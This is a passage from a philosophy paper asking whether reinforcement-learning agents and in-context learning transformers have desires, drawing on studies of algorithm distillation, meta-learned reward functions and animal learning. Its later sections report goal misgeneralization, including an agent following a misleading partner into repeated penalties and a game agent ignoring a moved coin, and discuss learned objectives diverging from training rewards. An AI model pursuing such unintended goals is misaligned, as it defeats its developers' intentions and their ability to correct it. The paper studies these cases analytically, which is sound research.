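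Arpaly and Schroeder would most naturally take the second. On their theory, a mouse that works out which spout is giving water is forming a belief about how to satisfy a desire it already has. They can still explain why the mice go on wanting water when the light is on, because they hold that a standing desire is a matter of how the reward system is organised. Nothing in these experiments stopped water from contributing to the mice's reward signals in general. The light in the plasticity experiment affected one region, and Blanco-Pozo and colleagues altered dopamine briefly on a quarter of trials.

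Pober identifies desire with expected reward. A burst at the outcome comes too late to change what the mouse expected on that trial, so he could accept that the desire does not depend on the outcome signal. The burst also made mice start the next trial sooner, which may fit his theory because it looks like an effect on motivation separate from any effect on what the mouse has learned about left and right. However, this is a single result from seven mice, and stimulation is a crude substitute for an expectation of water.

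The silencing experiment supports the second option without relying on the reward theory. With the orbitofrontal cortex shut down, mice stopped using recent rewards to guide their choices but still chose a spout. More plausibly, they lost only their knowledge of where to get water, since it would be strange to say that they stopped wanting it for one trial and began again on the next. This fits the mixed answer about the bandit network, but not the view that the desire is the momentary activity.

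By the end of training, a reward often made Sun and colleagues' rats more likely to leave, though they presumably wanted the milk as much as ever. An observer who judged the rats by how strongly a reward led them to repeat a choice would have concluded that their desire had faded.

Collins's results raise the same problem for the strength of desires, which the reward theory measures by how much learning their apparent satisfaction would cause. People with six pictures to remember learned much less from being told that they were right or wrong than people with two, but this is no reason to think they cared less about being right. A reward theorist can reasonably answer that the measure is the size of the reward signal, or the learning it would cause if memory were not overloaded. However, this makes the strength of a desire hard to infer from behaviour.

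Arpaly and Schroeder's possible reply about standing desires also has a limit. Suppose, in a stronger experiment, a drug stopped all lasting changes in the connections between a mouse's neurons, but its dopamine neurons still responded to water and it still licked the better spout. If desiring water means using representations of water to drive learning, the mouse no longer desires water, unless learning through changes in neural activity alone counts. If those representations only need to contribute to a reward signal, whether or not the signal produces learning, the mouse still desires water. Schroeder's account allows this second reading, but that reading removes much of the connection between desire and learning.

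## A transformer trained by imitation that learns from reward in its context

In the bandit network, and in Wang and colleagues' theory of the brain, the slow loop learns from reward. A theorist who places desire in the slow loop can therefore say that the network or the monkey has desires because reward shaped its connections. That explanation isn't available for algorithm distillation, a method whose slow loop trains a network to predict what other learners did, not to increase reward. The trained network still gets better at new tasks by responding to the rewards it receives.

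### Predicting a learner's next action

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a separate agent on each of many tasks. They save every observation, action and reward, from each agent's clumsy first attempts to its skilled last ones, and call this record a learning history. They then train a single transformer on all the histories.

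Transformers are the networks behind modern language models. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from one step to the next, but a transformer takes in a long stretch of the past again at every step and computes how much each earlier item should affect its output. This stretch is its context. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

where n runs over the tasks and t over the steps. The history up to the previous step is h_{t−1}, the current observation is o_t, and P_θ is the probability that the transformer gives to a_t, the action the recorded agent took next. If the transformer gave that action a probability of 0.8, the step adds 0.22 to the loss. If it gave 0.2, the step adds 1.61.

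The recorded action counts as correct whether it led toward the goal or away from it. Rewards appear only in the history h, as information that may help the prediction. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) notes that this objective differs from that of earlier meta-reinforcement learning, which usually tries to maximise return.

Imitation can still produce a learner because the recorded agents were improving. Suppose an agent wanders for three episodes and then finds the goal in the upper left corner. In later episodes it goes up and left more often. A transformer that connects the reward with the preceding moves will predict those later episodes better than one that ignores the reward, so training favours weights that make the connection.

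To test the transformer, Laskin and colleagues freeze its weights and give it a new task and an empty context. It now chooses the actions itself, by sampling from its predictions, and the program adds each observation, action and reward to the context. Once the context is full, the oldest entries drop out.

### Results on new tasks

In the test environments, an agent could not tell from its observations alone what it had to find.

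| Environment | What the agent has to find | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | An invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid | 1 each time it reaches the goal |
| Dark Room (Hard) | An invisible goal on a 17 × 17 grid | 1, once only |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door, on a 9 × 9 grid | 1 for each |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D pool, from camera images | 1 on reaching it |

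The transformer improved within its context in all four environments. Laskin and colleagues compared it with a recurrent network like Duan and colleagues', which they had trained for a billion steps to maximise reward and treated as a rough upper limit. The transformer matched that network in the Dark environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. An identical transformer trained only on records of expert agents mostly failed to improve, so a long context was not enough without training on examples of learning.

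The variety of training tasks also mattered. Dark Key-to-Door has 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door. Transformers trained on up to 18 of them did not improve at new ones, those trained on between 37 and 151 improved a little, and the best had trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

The transformer learned from the histories of a UCB algorithm on ten-lever bandits in which the odd-numbered levers were usually better. In the test, the even-numbered levers were usually better, and the transformer still did nearly as well as UCB. The recurrent network did well only on problems like those in its training.

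The transformer could not learn from reward when its context was too short. It showed the first signs of learning with a context about one episode long, and it needed two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) likewise calls it crucial that the training segments span several episodes.

Since old entries drop out, the transformer's first lucky discovery of the goal disappears from its context after a few episodes. It keeps going to the goal because each new success adds evidence of the goal's position to the context. What it has learned about the task therefore lasts only as long as it keeps acting on that knowledge. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) adds a second transformer that compresses old history into a fixed number of memory entries. This matched the original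 method's final performance with a much shorter context, and it makes the memory more like a recurrent network's hidden state.

### Training on the best action instead

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains a similar network, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to predict the best action instead of the recorded one. Each training example contains a record of actions and rewards in a task, a current state, and the best action in that state. The record can come from random behaviour.

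On bandits with five levers, this transformer kept its regret as low as UCB and Thompson sampling did, although nobody had trained it to explore. It explores because it samples from its predictions, which are spread over several levers while its record of pulls is short. Lee and colleagues also tested it in a 10 × 10 Dark Room with goals that were new to it. Given records of random wandering that had earned 1.1 on average, it earned 61.5. Algorithm distillation did worse with random records, because it learns to improve on the policy in its context, not necessarily to find the best one.

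Algorithm distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer both train a transformer to predict actions, not to collect reward. In algorithm distillation, reward influenced the agents that produced the training histories, while for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer it determines which action is labeled correct.

### Two similar networks with different histories

In Dark Room, the distilled transformer and the recurrent network behave in much the same way. With their weights fixed, both search for the goal, find it and return to it. If desire belongs to the outer loop, the recurrent network may want to reach the goal but the transformer does not, because the recurrent network was trained by reward and the transformer by prediction. Butlin (2022) holds that reinforcement learning produces goals and supervised learning does not, which implies the same result unless learning within the context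 also counts as reinforcement learning. He did not discuss this pair of networks.

A defender of the outer loop could accept this, since on many theories what a state represents depends partly on its history. They could also say that reward did shape the transformer indirectly, through the agents it learned to imitate. But those agents have their own weights, which the transformer never receives. If learning from other agents' record of reward is enough, then the transformer's own outer loop no longer carries the desire.

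The outer loop's objective has little to do with what the transformer pursues. If the recorded agents had learned to avoid the goal, the formula for L would be the same, but the transformer would learn to stay away from any square that had given it a 1. What it treats as good or bad depends on the behaviour in the histories, which training builds into the weights.

This fits the mixed answer about the bandit network, on which the weights hold the lasting readiness to treat something as reward. If the frozen bandit network wants payouts, it seems that a transformer with a similar readiness would want them too, even though it acquired that readiness by imitation.

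Pober's theory is harder to apply here because the distilled transformer outputs only actions, whereas the bandit network had an output for expected reward. Some of the recorded agents had critics that estimated value, but the histories contain none of those estimates. The transformer may still have developed an internal expectation of reward, because this helps it predict actions. Whether it has desires on Pober's theory would depend on whether it developed one.

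### Butlin's argument about seeing reward

Butlin discussed algorithm distillation in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a May 2026 talk at *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Butlin asked whether a reward could give an AI system a valenced experience, which is a conscious experience that feels good or bad, but set aside whether the system is conscious at all.

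On his account, a valenced experience picks out something present or imagined, such as a state, an action or a stimulus. It also motivates the system to respond in a way that amounts to evaluating that thing, such as continuing an action or learning to pursue a state in future. He more tentatively suggests that the experience influences further thinking and does not cause action directly.

He then considers a feedforward network, which computes each output from the present input alone, in model-free training. The argument runs as follows:

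1. The network takes in an observation and computes an action. This single run from input to output is a forward pass.
2. The reward arrives after the pass has finished, and the training program uses it to change the weights.
3. The reward therefore makes no difference to how the network processed that observation.
4. An experience of the observation as good or bad would have to arise during a forward pass.
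5. So the reward does not cause the network to have such an experience.

One of his slides quotes Andy Han's slogan "Models don't see reward". An earlier blog post, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, questions the similar idea that models try to get more reward because developers give it to them.

Butlin uses algorithm distillation as an example of how a reward could cause a valenced experience after all. Suppose the transformer moves onto the goal at time step 12 and receives a reward of 1. The forward pass for that time step has already finished, so step 3 of the argument still holds for it. But at time step 13 the context contains the position, the move and the reward together. The transformer can link the reward with what came before it, and this can change what it does next. The exception depends on the reward being an input, not on training by imitation, so the frozen bandit network should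 qualify as well.

Part of this strengthens the doubt about whether the outer loop meets the reward theory's condition for desire, because the weight update does not depend on the network representing the reward. In algorithm distillation, the network processes the reward and so can at least represent it.

Step 4 does not carry over to standing desires, because it is about experiences, which happen at particular times, while a standing desire need not arise during any forward pass. Someone could accept Butlin's whole argument and still think that ordinary training gives a feedforward network desires, stored in the weights that the rewards have changed.

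He says that feeling motivated to do something is not a valenced experience. He therefore doubts that the outputs of a DQN, a network that computes a value for each available action, are valenced experiences. He thinks they are more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the system's evaluation. But the action-based theory requires a desire to move the agent, and so does Pober's account of occurrent desire. The outputs of a DQN may therefore be better candidates for desire than for pleasure.

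Butlin also sees no reason to think that a system must still be in training to have valenced experiences. He mentions AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose value network evaluates possible future positions during play without any reward signal. If desire doesn't require ongoing training either, freezing a network's weights should not remove its desires.

Berg (2026), by contrast, argues in *Why Learning Requires Feeling* that if learning requires feeling, then training modern AI systems already produces experience on a large scale. In algorithm distillation, the feelings would presumably attach to the transformer's errors in predicting actions, not to the rewards in the maze. So even if Berg is right, the training would not show that the transformer wants to reach the goal.

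### The objection that the network only imitates learning

A critic can say that the transformer predicts what a learner would do next, which is different from learning, much as an actor can play a hungry man without being hungry.

One version of this objection, made in the LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, is that the tasks are simple. The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so a transformer could succeed by going to where a rewarded episode in its context ended, or wandering about if there was none. The post predicts that such a transformer could not learn a really different task, such as collecting keys and opening boxes. It also explains that the transformer trained on experts failed because every episode in its training data ended in success, so it had no chance to learn what to do when no reward came.

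The post gives a good reason not to credit the transformer with a general learning algorithm, but that reason matters less for desire. An animal that goes back to where it last found food follows much the same rule, and few people would take this as evidence that it doesn't want food. On the action-based theory, a simple rule may even be enough for desire. The rule's simplicity is more of a problem for reward theorists, who have to decide, as with the bandit network, whether a fixed response to reward counts as learning.

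In the other version, the transformer might use rewards to estimate how good an agent it is supposed to be imitating, and act at that level. A history with more rewards probably comes from a later stage of the recorded agent's training, when it was more skilled. A reward would then improve the transformer's behaviour without being something it pursues. An experiment by Laskin and colleagues gives this some support. They filled the context with the behaviour of a partly trained agent, and the better that agent was, the faster the transformer reached near-optimal behaviour.

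This cannot be the whole explanation, because knowing that the agent is skilled does not reveal where the goal is. In a new Dark Room task, the transformer has to use the location where it received the reward. Still, Son, Lee and Kim (2025) report in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* that these transformers inherit poor behaviour from the algorithms they imitate, mainly because those algorithms update gradually. Son and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the transformer simulate the results of possible actions before choosing one.

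The transformer learned new tasks from fewer steps than the agents it imitated, but this doesn't answer the critic, because its training data made those agents look faster than they were. Most of them had explored in parallel, with as many as 100 copies sharing what they learned, so the history of one copy looks like the record of a very fast learner. For agents without parallel copies, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode, which had a similar effect.

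Imitating some activities amounts to doing them. An apprentice who copies a cook by tasting a sauce and then adding salt corrects the sauce. Likewise, a transformer that copies how a learner responds to reward collects more real reward from its own task, so to that extent its imitation is learning.

Once training has stopped, the transformer seems less likely to want only to predict well, as an apprentice might want only to copy the cook without caring how the sauce tastes. It no longer has a recorded agent to match or any feedback on whether its predictions are accurate, but rewards still arrive and change its choices. However, if the recorded agents had all stopped improving at a mediocre level, the transformer would probably stop there too, because it responds to reward as they did. That may fall short of trying to get as much reward as possible.

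### What such transformers compute

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether transformers trained to imitate a learning algorithm reproduce its internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. It used three algorithms whose internal quantities can all be computed exactly. These were a Bayesian method for choosing what to investigate, UCB, and Q-learning, which keeps a value for each action in each state and corrects it by a prediction error. In tests, the trained transformers reproduced the algorithms' choices, internal states and updates much more closely than random transformers did. However, a random transformer is a weak baseline, and researchers may be able to reconstruct an internal state that the network does not use.

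Another study, *From Memories to Maps* (2025), suggests that some transformers develop methods of their own. It trained a transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The transformer's strategy matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning. The model stored the results of intermediate calculations in its memory of past steps and looked them up when it had to choose. This resembles remembering particular events more than gradually adjusting values.

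Lee and colleagues proved that, with perfect training and certain other assumptions, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer behaves like posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) divides this behavior into three steps. The transformer implicitly works out how likely each task is given its context, picks one task at random according to those probabilities, and takes the best action for that task. If this account held in practice, rewards would affect the transformer only as evidence about its task, and the objection that it infers rather than learns would apply.

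Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler*, tested this on bandits. An ideal posterior sampler's choices depend only on the number of pulls of each lever and its total winnings. So they first reordered the pulls, or replaced each lever's rewards with values close to that lever's average, and checked whether the transformer's choices changed. An ideal reasoner also cannot expect its opinion to move in a particular direction. Someone who expects to be more confident in the left lever after ten more pulls should already be more confident now. To test this, they generated imagined future pulls from the transformer's own predictions and checked whether its choice probabilities drifted on average.

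The Decision-Pretrained Transformer failed the first test in every setting. The second test requires reward predictions, which it does not make, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. Both variants also failed the first test. One failed the second test in every setting, and the other failed it in all but two. The variant with the two exceptions learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. It is the closest of the models to algorithm distillation, which Chen and colleagues did not test. On one type of bandit, its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling even though it failed both tests.

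Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small biases, so a transformer that fails may still be close to the ideal. Failure also does not show that the transformer learns from reward in the sense the reward theory needs, because inaccurate inference would fail too. But it weakens any argument that relies on the theorem to treat these networks as pure inference machines.

The best transformer for a reward theorist who requires a prediction error is the one that imitates Q-learning, since Q-learning is built around such an error. *Agentic In-Context Learning* reports that this transformer's performance deteriorated more over longer runs than that of the other two. Q-learning computes each update from the values left by the previous update, so small errors can build up, whereas UCB needs only running totals.

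## Agents whose slow and fast loops pursue different things

The bandit network, the monkeys and the mice all ended up pursuing roughly what their slow loops had rewarded. If an agent's two loops favour different things, what it wants depends on which loop carries its desire. Some researchers have built agents of this kind by letting a slow search choose a learner's reward function. Others have found one by accident after ordinary training.

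### Searching for a reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked why animals find some things rewarding in the first place. They treat evolution as a slow search over reward functions. The search judges a reward function by its owner's reproductive success, or fitness, and each animal learns during its life from the reward function it was born with. The best reward function is

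r* = arg max_r E[ F(h) ]

where h is the history of a whole life spent learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over the environments the animal might be born into. The expression "arg max" picks the r that makes this average largest. The learner receives r at every step but never receives F.

This learner is simpler than the bandit network. It uses Q-learning with a table of stored values, so its fast learning changes those values, not just activity. The two loops still have the same relation, since the slow one works across many lives and the fast one within a single life.

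In the first experiment, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners change from life to life. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one time step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst.

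The obvious reward functions reward the agent for not being hungry and ignore thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best of these penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Fitness peaked at this difference of 0.04. With some other reward functions, the agent valued not being thirsty so much that it ate too little.

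In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a forager whose reward function differed even more from fitness. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent can see it only when standing on its square. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The search could combine a reward for eating with a novelty reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place.

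| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An action that the agent last took ten steps ago has a novelty of 0.9, which earns 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89. Eating a worm earns 0.147, about a sixth as much. Yet the agent with this reward function ate far more worms than the one rewarded only for eating. The learner treats its current observation as the complete state, so it keeps predicting worms where it has found them before. With a reward only for eating, it usually got stuck and did worse than an agent moving at random. The reward for novelty made it search each corridor in turn.

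Singh and colleagues conclude that such rewards make up for a learner's limitations. An agent with enough time and a full view of its surroundings could do as well with a reward for fitness alone. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that creatures do better to value things like eating and sex unless they understand the world perfectly, in which case they would do best to aim directly at having descendants. The experiments are small, and the researchers chose which features the search could reward. The experiments show that a reward function can serve fitness better by rewarding other things, but they don't show which rewards evolution would find.

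### What these learners would want

Singh and colleagues discuss motivation, not theories of desire, so the verdicts here come from applying those theories. If desire depends on the slow search, the forager wants worms and explores only to find them. If it depends on the learner's own reward function, the forager mostly wants to do things it hasn't done recently, and wants worms less strongly.

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory supports the second verdict, provided that the agent represents these things, because the learner's reward function determines what drives its learning. The theory also distinguishes between two agents that might behave identically. An agent rewarded only for eating could learn to visit the water, because value would spread back from the food to the drink that made eating possible, so its desire for water would be instrumental. The agent penalised for thirst would intrinsically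 desire to be free of it.

Another of their experiments makes it hard to place the desire in the slow search. Two boxes stand in corners of the grid, and to get food, the agent has to open a closed box and eat at once. In one version, the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still favours opening them, so the agent spends its early life doing so and already knows what to do when the food arrives. Until then, it has never come across food, so nothing in its experience could lead it to treat a box as a means to eating. Anyone who thinks it opens these empty boxes because it wants food has to attribute that desire to the search that produced the agent.

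It is less clear that the agent wants open boxes. When it is hungry, the best reward function gives it −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 otherwise, so it may only dislike half-open boxes less than everything else. Singh and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is best, and adding 0.05 turns these values into 0.04 and 0. The reward theory distinguishes desires from aversions by separate reward and punishment systems, but this learner has a single scale, so the theory gives no clear answer. The constant does affect learning, because when most rewards are negative, actions the agent hasn't tried look better than familiar ones.

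On Pober's theory, the agent would come to want open boxes only as it learned to expect something from them, because its stored values at birth are tiny random numbers. On the original theory, its reward function could give it that desire from the start.

### An agent that follows a bad guide

The second case involves a recurrent network much closer to the one trained on bandits. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) trained agents to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. The program picks a repeating order at random and hides it from the agent. The agent gets a reward of 1 for visiting the next correct sphere and −1 for visiting a wrong one. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a one in twelve chance of being correct.

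During training, a scripted partner visited the spheres in a correct order and sometimes disappeared. The agent earned reward only for its own visits, not for following. The researchers also trained the network to predict the partner's position, to encourage it to pay attention to the partner. With its weights fixed, the network could follow a partner through a new landscape, remember the order and carry on alone. Two orders were always correct, one the reverse of the other, and in 1,000 trials every full circuit the agent completed went in the direction its partner had shown.

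Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) report in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when the partner visited the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent still followed it, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

Shah and colleagues state that the network received its past reward as an observation, a design the Cultural General Intelligence Team modelled on the networks of Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues. The network received this information at each step but did not use it to change course, so Butlin's argument that models do not see reward cannot explain the failure.

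The Cultural General Intelligence Team had seen signs of this in their own agent. It kept following a partner that was right for 900 steps and then went wrong. After a partner had shown a wrong route and disappeared, the agent repeated that route alone. One unit in its memory became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whatever reward it received there, although one such unit doesn't show that the rest of the network ignored reward.

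Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

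In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the behaviour of the agent with the bad guide fits a desire to follow the partner. It also fits a desire to visit the spheres in the right order, combined with a belief that the partner knows that order. The reward doesn't determine what the agent wanted, and neither does their definition of a goal. They define a goal by behaviour, and state that a system need not represent it internally or have a "desire" to pursue it.

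The penalties should have weakened such a belief, but the agent's training may explain why they did not. During training, the partner was sometimes absent but never wrong. An ideal learner that assigned zero probability to a misleading partner would never come to suspect one, however many penalties it received, and would have to attribute them to something else, such as its own clumsiness. The behavioural test cannot distinguish this explanation from indifference to reward. To tell them apart, researchers would need to show that the network represents the correct order separately from the partner's route, or that the penalties change something in the network that affects its choices.

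The same team's agents did learn to use reward in an easier setting, a small flat world with four spheres. They were trained with the same reward rule as the others, but late in training they no longer needed the partner and found the order by trial and error. This experimenting did not appear when the researchers kept enlarging the world as the agent improved, presumably because following the partner was still the better way to earn reward. So the slow loop's objective did not determine whether the fast loop changed the agent's behavior after a penalty.

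On the reward theory, an agent that follows its partner in this way may have no intrinsic desires in its fast loop. It learns within an episode, since it remembers a route, but if the penalties make no difference, this is not learning from reward. On the action-based theory, the agent could still have a desire to stay with its partner, or a desire for the right order if it has the mistaken belief.

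### Learned objectives and the claim that reward is not the target

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced a framework that separates the objective a training process optimises from the one the trained system pursues. They were mainly concerned with trained networks that themselves search for good actions, guided by an explicitly represented objective. Shah and colleagues do not require such a search, since a network can pursue the wrong goal without one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes an intermediate position, in which an internally represented goal can be either a learned model of reward or another representation that plays a similar role.

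An agent can learn an objective that its reward function does not reward, unlike the thirst objective in Singh and colleagues' first experiment. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where apples gave a reward of 1 and monsters took 1 away. Shields gave no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, and then played for 200 steps. It still collected too many shields and too few apples after the monsters were gone. It could see the whole grid, so a lack of information does not explain this behaviour. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not make this mistake.

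The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not what a trained agent aims at. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting agent need not seek reward or even represent it. The agents in the coin and shield examples fit this description because they acquired tendencies that had accompanied reward and kept them when the reward stopped.

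One reply is that designers can build an agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction. Steven Byrnes, who disputes part of Wang and colleagues' theory of the cortex, discusses such agents but denies that they generally aim at the reward signal, because they choose by their own learned estimates, which attach value to things in their model of the world, such as food or friendship. Byrnes accepts that the reward signal may become one of these things, since it may get some of the credit if the agent happens to be thinking of it when an unexpected reward arrives. He expects the agent's desire for reward to be weak and one of many desires.

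The frozen bandit network gives another reason to doubt Turner's claim in some cases, because something close to reward has become its target. The network depends on its reward input, so if an experimenter set that input to 1 after every pull of a lever that really paid nothing, the network would presumably keep pulling it.

The agent that followed its partner received the same kind of input but did not come to aim at it. This is plausibly because training did not require it to, since the agent usually had a more informative guide than its own reward. So Turner's claim seems to hold for some meta-trained agents but not others.

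### Aims that the agent cannot choose

A defender of the outer loop could reply that lower-level aims matter less than whatever sets them. Chandra Sripada (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, supplies a premise for this argument, though he is asking whether we can blame such agents, not what they desire. On his account, the reward function fixes what an agent seeks for its own sake. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if it acts knowingly and competently, it can only choose cheese. Learning makes it better at getting cheese but cannot change the reward function, because the reward function determines what counts as better.

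Sripada allows that people come to care about new things. A child may learn to care about a football team through an innate liking for athletic display and time spent with his father and friends. The team then becomes a source of reward signals. But in Sripada's view, biology fixed the basis for this attachment, and so limits what the child can come to care about.

He also considers an agent that learns which reward function to have. To choose among candidates, it needs a higher-order reward function, which must be fixed in advance. That function limits which lower-order reward functions the agent can knowingly and competently choose.

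An outside search chose the reward function of Singh and colleagues' forager according to fitness, which the forager itself has no access to. The forager can knowingly and competently explore a corridor in a world where exploring has become fatal. This counts against the view that the highest fixed standard determines what an agent ultimately wants, since that view implies that the forager wants fitness. Sripada's constraint applies to a single agent that makes the higher-order choice itself, so it does not show that the aims of a separate selecting process belong to the agent.

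Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that does choose its own goals. At any time it has one goal, a state that it rewards itself with 1 for reaching. It picks goals by their expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it would meet on the way. Suppose that the goal is two steps away, γ is 0.9, and the agent's value estimates for its current state and the next are V₀ and V₁. The first error is 0.9V₁ − V₀ and the second is 1 − V₁. Their discounted sum is

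(0.9V₁ − V₀) + 0.9(1 − V₁) = 0.9 − V₀

The middle estimate cancels out. If V₀ is 0.4 and the correct value is 0.9, the goal yields 0.5 of surprise. Once the agent has learned the correct value, the goal yields no surprise, and the agent looks for another goal.

This agent would move on from any goal it had mastered, whereas Juan still wants his partner's smile even when he fully expects it. On the reward theory, a goal is a reward for Gershman's agent only while the agent has chosen it, so its desires for particular goals would come and go. Any lasting desire it has would be for something like progress.

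Gershman emphasises that the higher-order standard comes from the agent itself, because it depends on the agent's own estimates. The goals it picks do come from the agent, but the designer supplies the rule for scoring them, and the agent does not revise that rule. Sripada's point therefore still holds. His constraint also bears more on desire here than in the forager's case, because the higher-order rule operates inside the agent when the agent chooses what to pursue.

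### What teaches and what the agent seeks

In Sripada's account, the reward function both trains the agent and defines its aim. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that in natural agents the same thing does not do both. If reward is the innate signal set off by things such as rich food, it can train the agent, but science and love become mere ways of producing the signal. If reward is instead the achievement of a person's goals, it can be an aim, but then it is hard to explain how anyone learns new goals without already having a target for the learning.

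He proposes that reward signals are evidence. The mind represents and tries to obtain a quantity he calls basic value, and a reward signal indicates how much of it something has. He compares this to sight, where a signal on the retina informs us about the distance of an object but isn't what we see. Other evidence can count too. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting it again. An artificial reward signal resembles an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know where it comes from.

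Basic value need not exist outside the mind. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness in a world that may contain none, and whose actions we can still explain by what he represents. The account also allows for failure, since a person whose basic value is healthy eating will not learn the right values if sweetness is the only signal.

On this view, what an agent with two loops seeks depends on what it represents, whichever loop's reward taught it. The agent with the bad guide either did not represent a value that its penalties were evidence about, or failed to use the evidence. Singh and colleagues' learners represent only expected reward, so nothing in them corresponds to a basic value distinct from the reward signal. This limits how well the view applies to such learners, but it is not an objection to de Font-Reaulx, whose theory concerns natural minds.

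Byrnes similarly divides a learning system into an agent that plans according to its desires and a simple editor that changes those desires. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the editor lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. The system as a whole may maximise reward, but the desires belong to the part that plans.

The two loops can also conflict. A person may not mind if their favourite ice cream changes from chocolate to strawberry, but would mind very much if their brain gradually made them stop loving their children. People can therefore have desires about the process that changes their desires, which is hard to explain if their desires are located in that process.

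In a recurrent network, weight training corresponds to the editor and the trained network to the part that plans. Byrnes does not make this comparison himself, and it needs some care because he is describing learning during a life. He attributes the reward function and the learning algorithm to evolution, which he treats as a third process that precedes the editor.

### Evolution or learning in a lifetime

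Whether weight training carries desire therefore depends partly on which of Byrnes's processes it resembles, evolution or learning within a lifetime. Evolution selects for reproductive success and gave people a liking for sweet food and sex, but few would infer that everyone wants as many descendants as possible. Learning within a lifetime, like Juan's on the dance floor, seems closer to a person's desires.

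Weight training resembles evolution in what it stores. Singh and colleagues distinguish adaptation to a single environment, such as learning where the water is, from adaptation to whatever all the environments share, such as the need to drink. Weight training on bandits likewise stores what the tasks have in common and leaves the hidden state to learn about the particular levers. A frozen network also resembles an animal born with its instincts, with no further contact with whatever shaped them.

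Weight training looks more like learning than like evolution, because it adjusts one continuing network in response to that network's own actions and rewards, while evolution compares the lives of many different individuals. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the corresponding process takes place in a single monkey's brain, so by any ordinary standard it is learning within a lifetime.

Comparing training to evolution and comparing it to learning in a lifetime give different accounts of what the agent that followed the bad guide wanted. If its training was like evolution, the right order was only the standard that shaped it, and its own desires depend on what the trained network pursues, which may be staying with its partner. If its training was like learning in a lifetime, correct spheres were rewards for it, and it learned to follow as a way of getting them. This second reading still requires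 the network to represent what earned the reward. It also has trouble with the test, when the weights were frozen and no reward could train them, because the agent would still have wanted the right order only if a desire can outlast the learning it used to drive.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent whose weights never stop updating. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them remain. While the agent was unskilled, chopping more was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave enough standing. They classify its behaviour when its early success peaked as pursuing a misgeneralized goal, chopping as fast as possible. On the reward theory, if this training counts as learning in a lifetime, the agent may have wanted the same thing throughout and only later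 learned how to get it.

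## Language models that receive rewards in the prompt

Developers train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text, much as algorithm distillation teaches a transformer to predict a learner's actions. In the second, shorter stage, developers adjust the model's weights so that it earns more reward. The weights then stay fixed, but a user can still put examples, corrections or scores in the prompt, which may change the model's behaviour. If such a model has desires, they might depend on either stage of training or on what happens during use.

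### Two slow processes and a fast one

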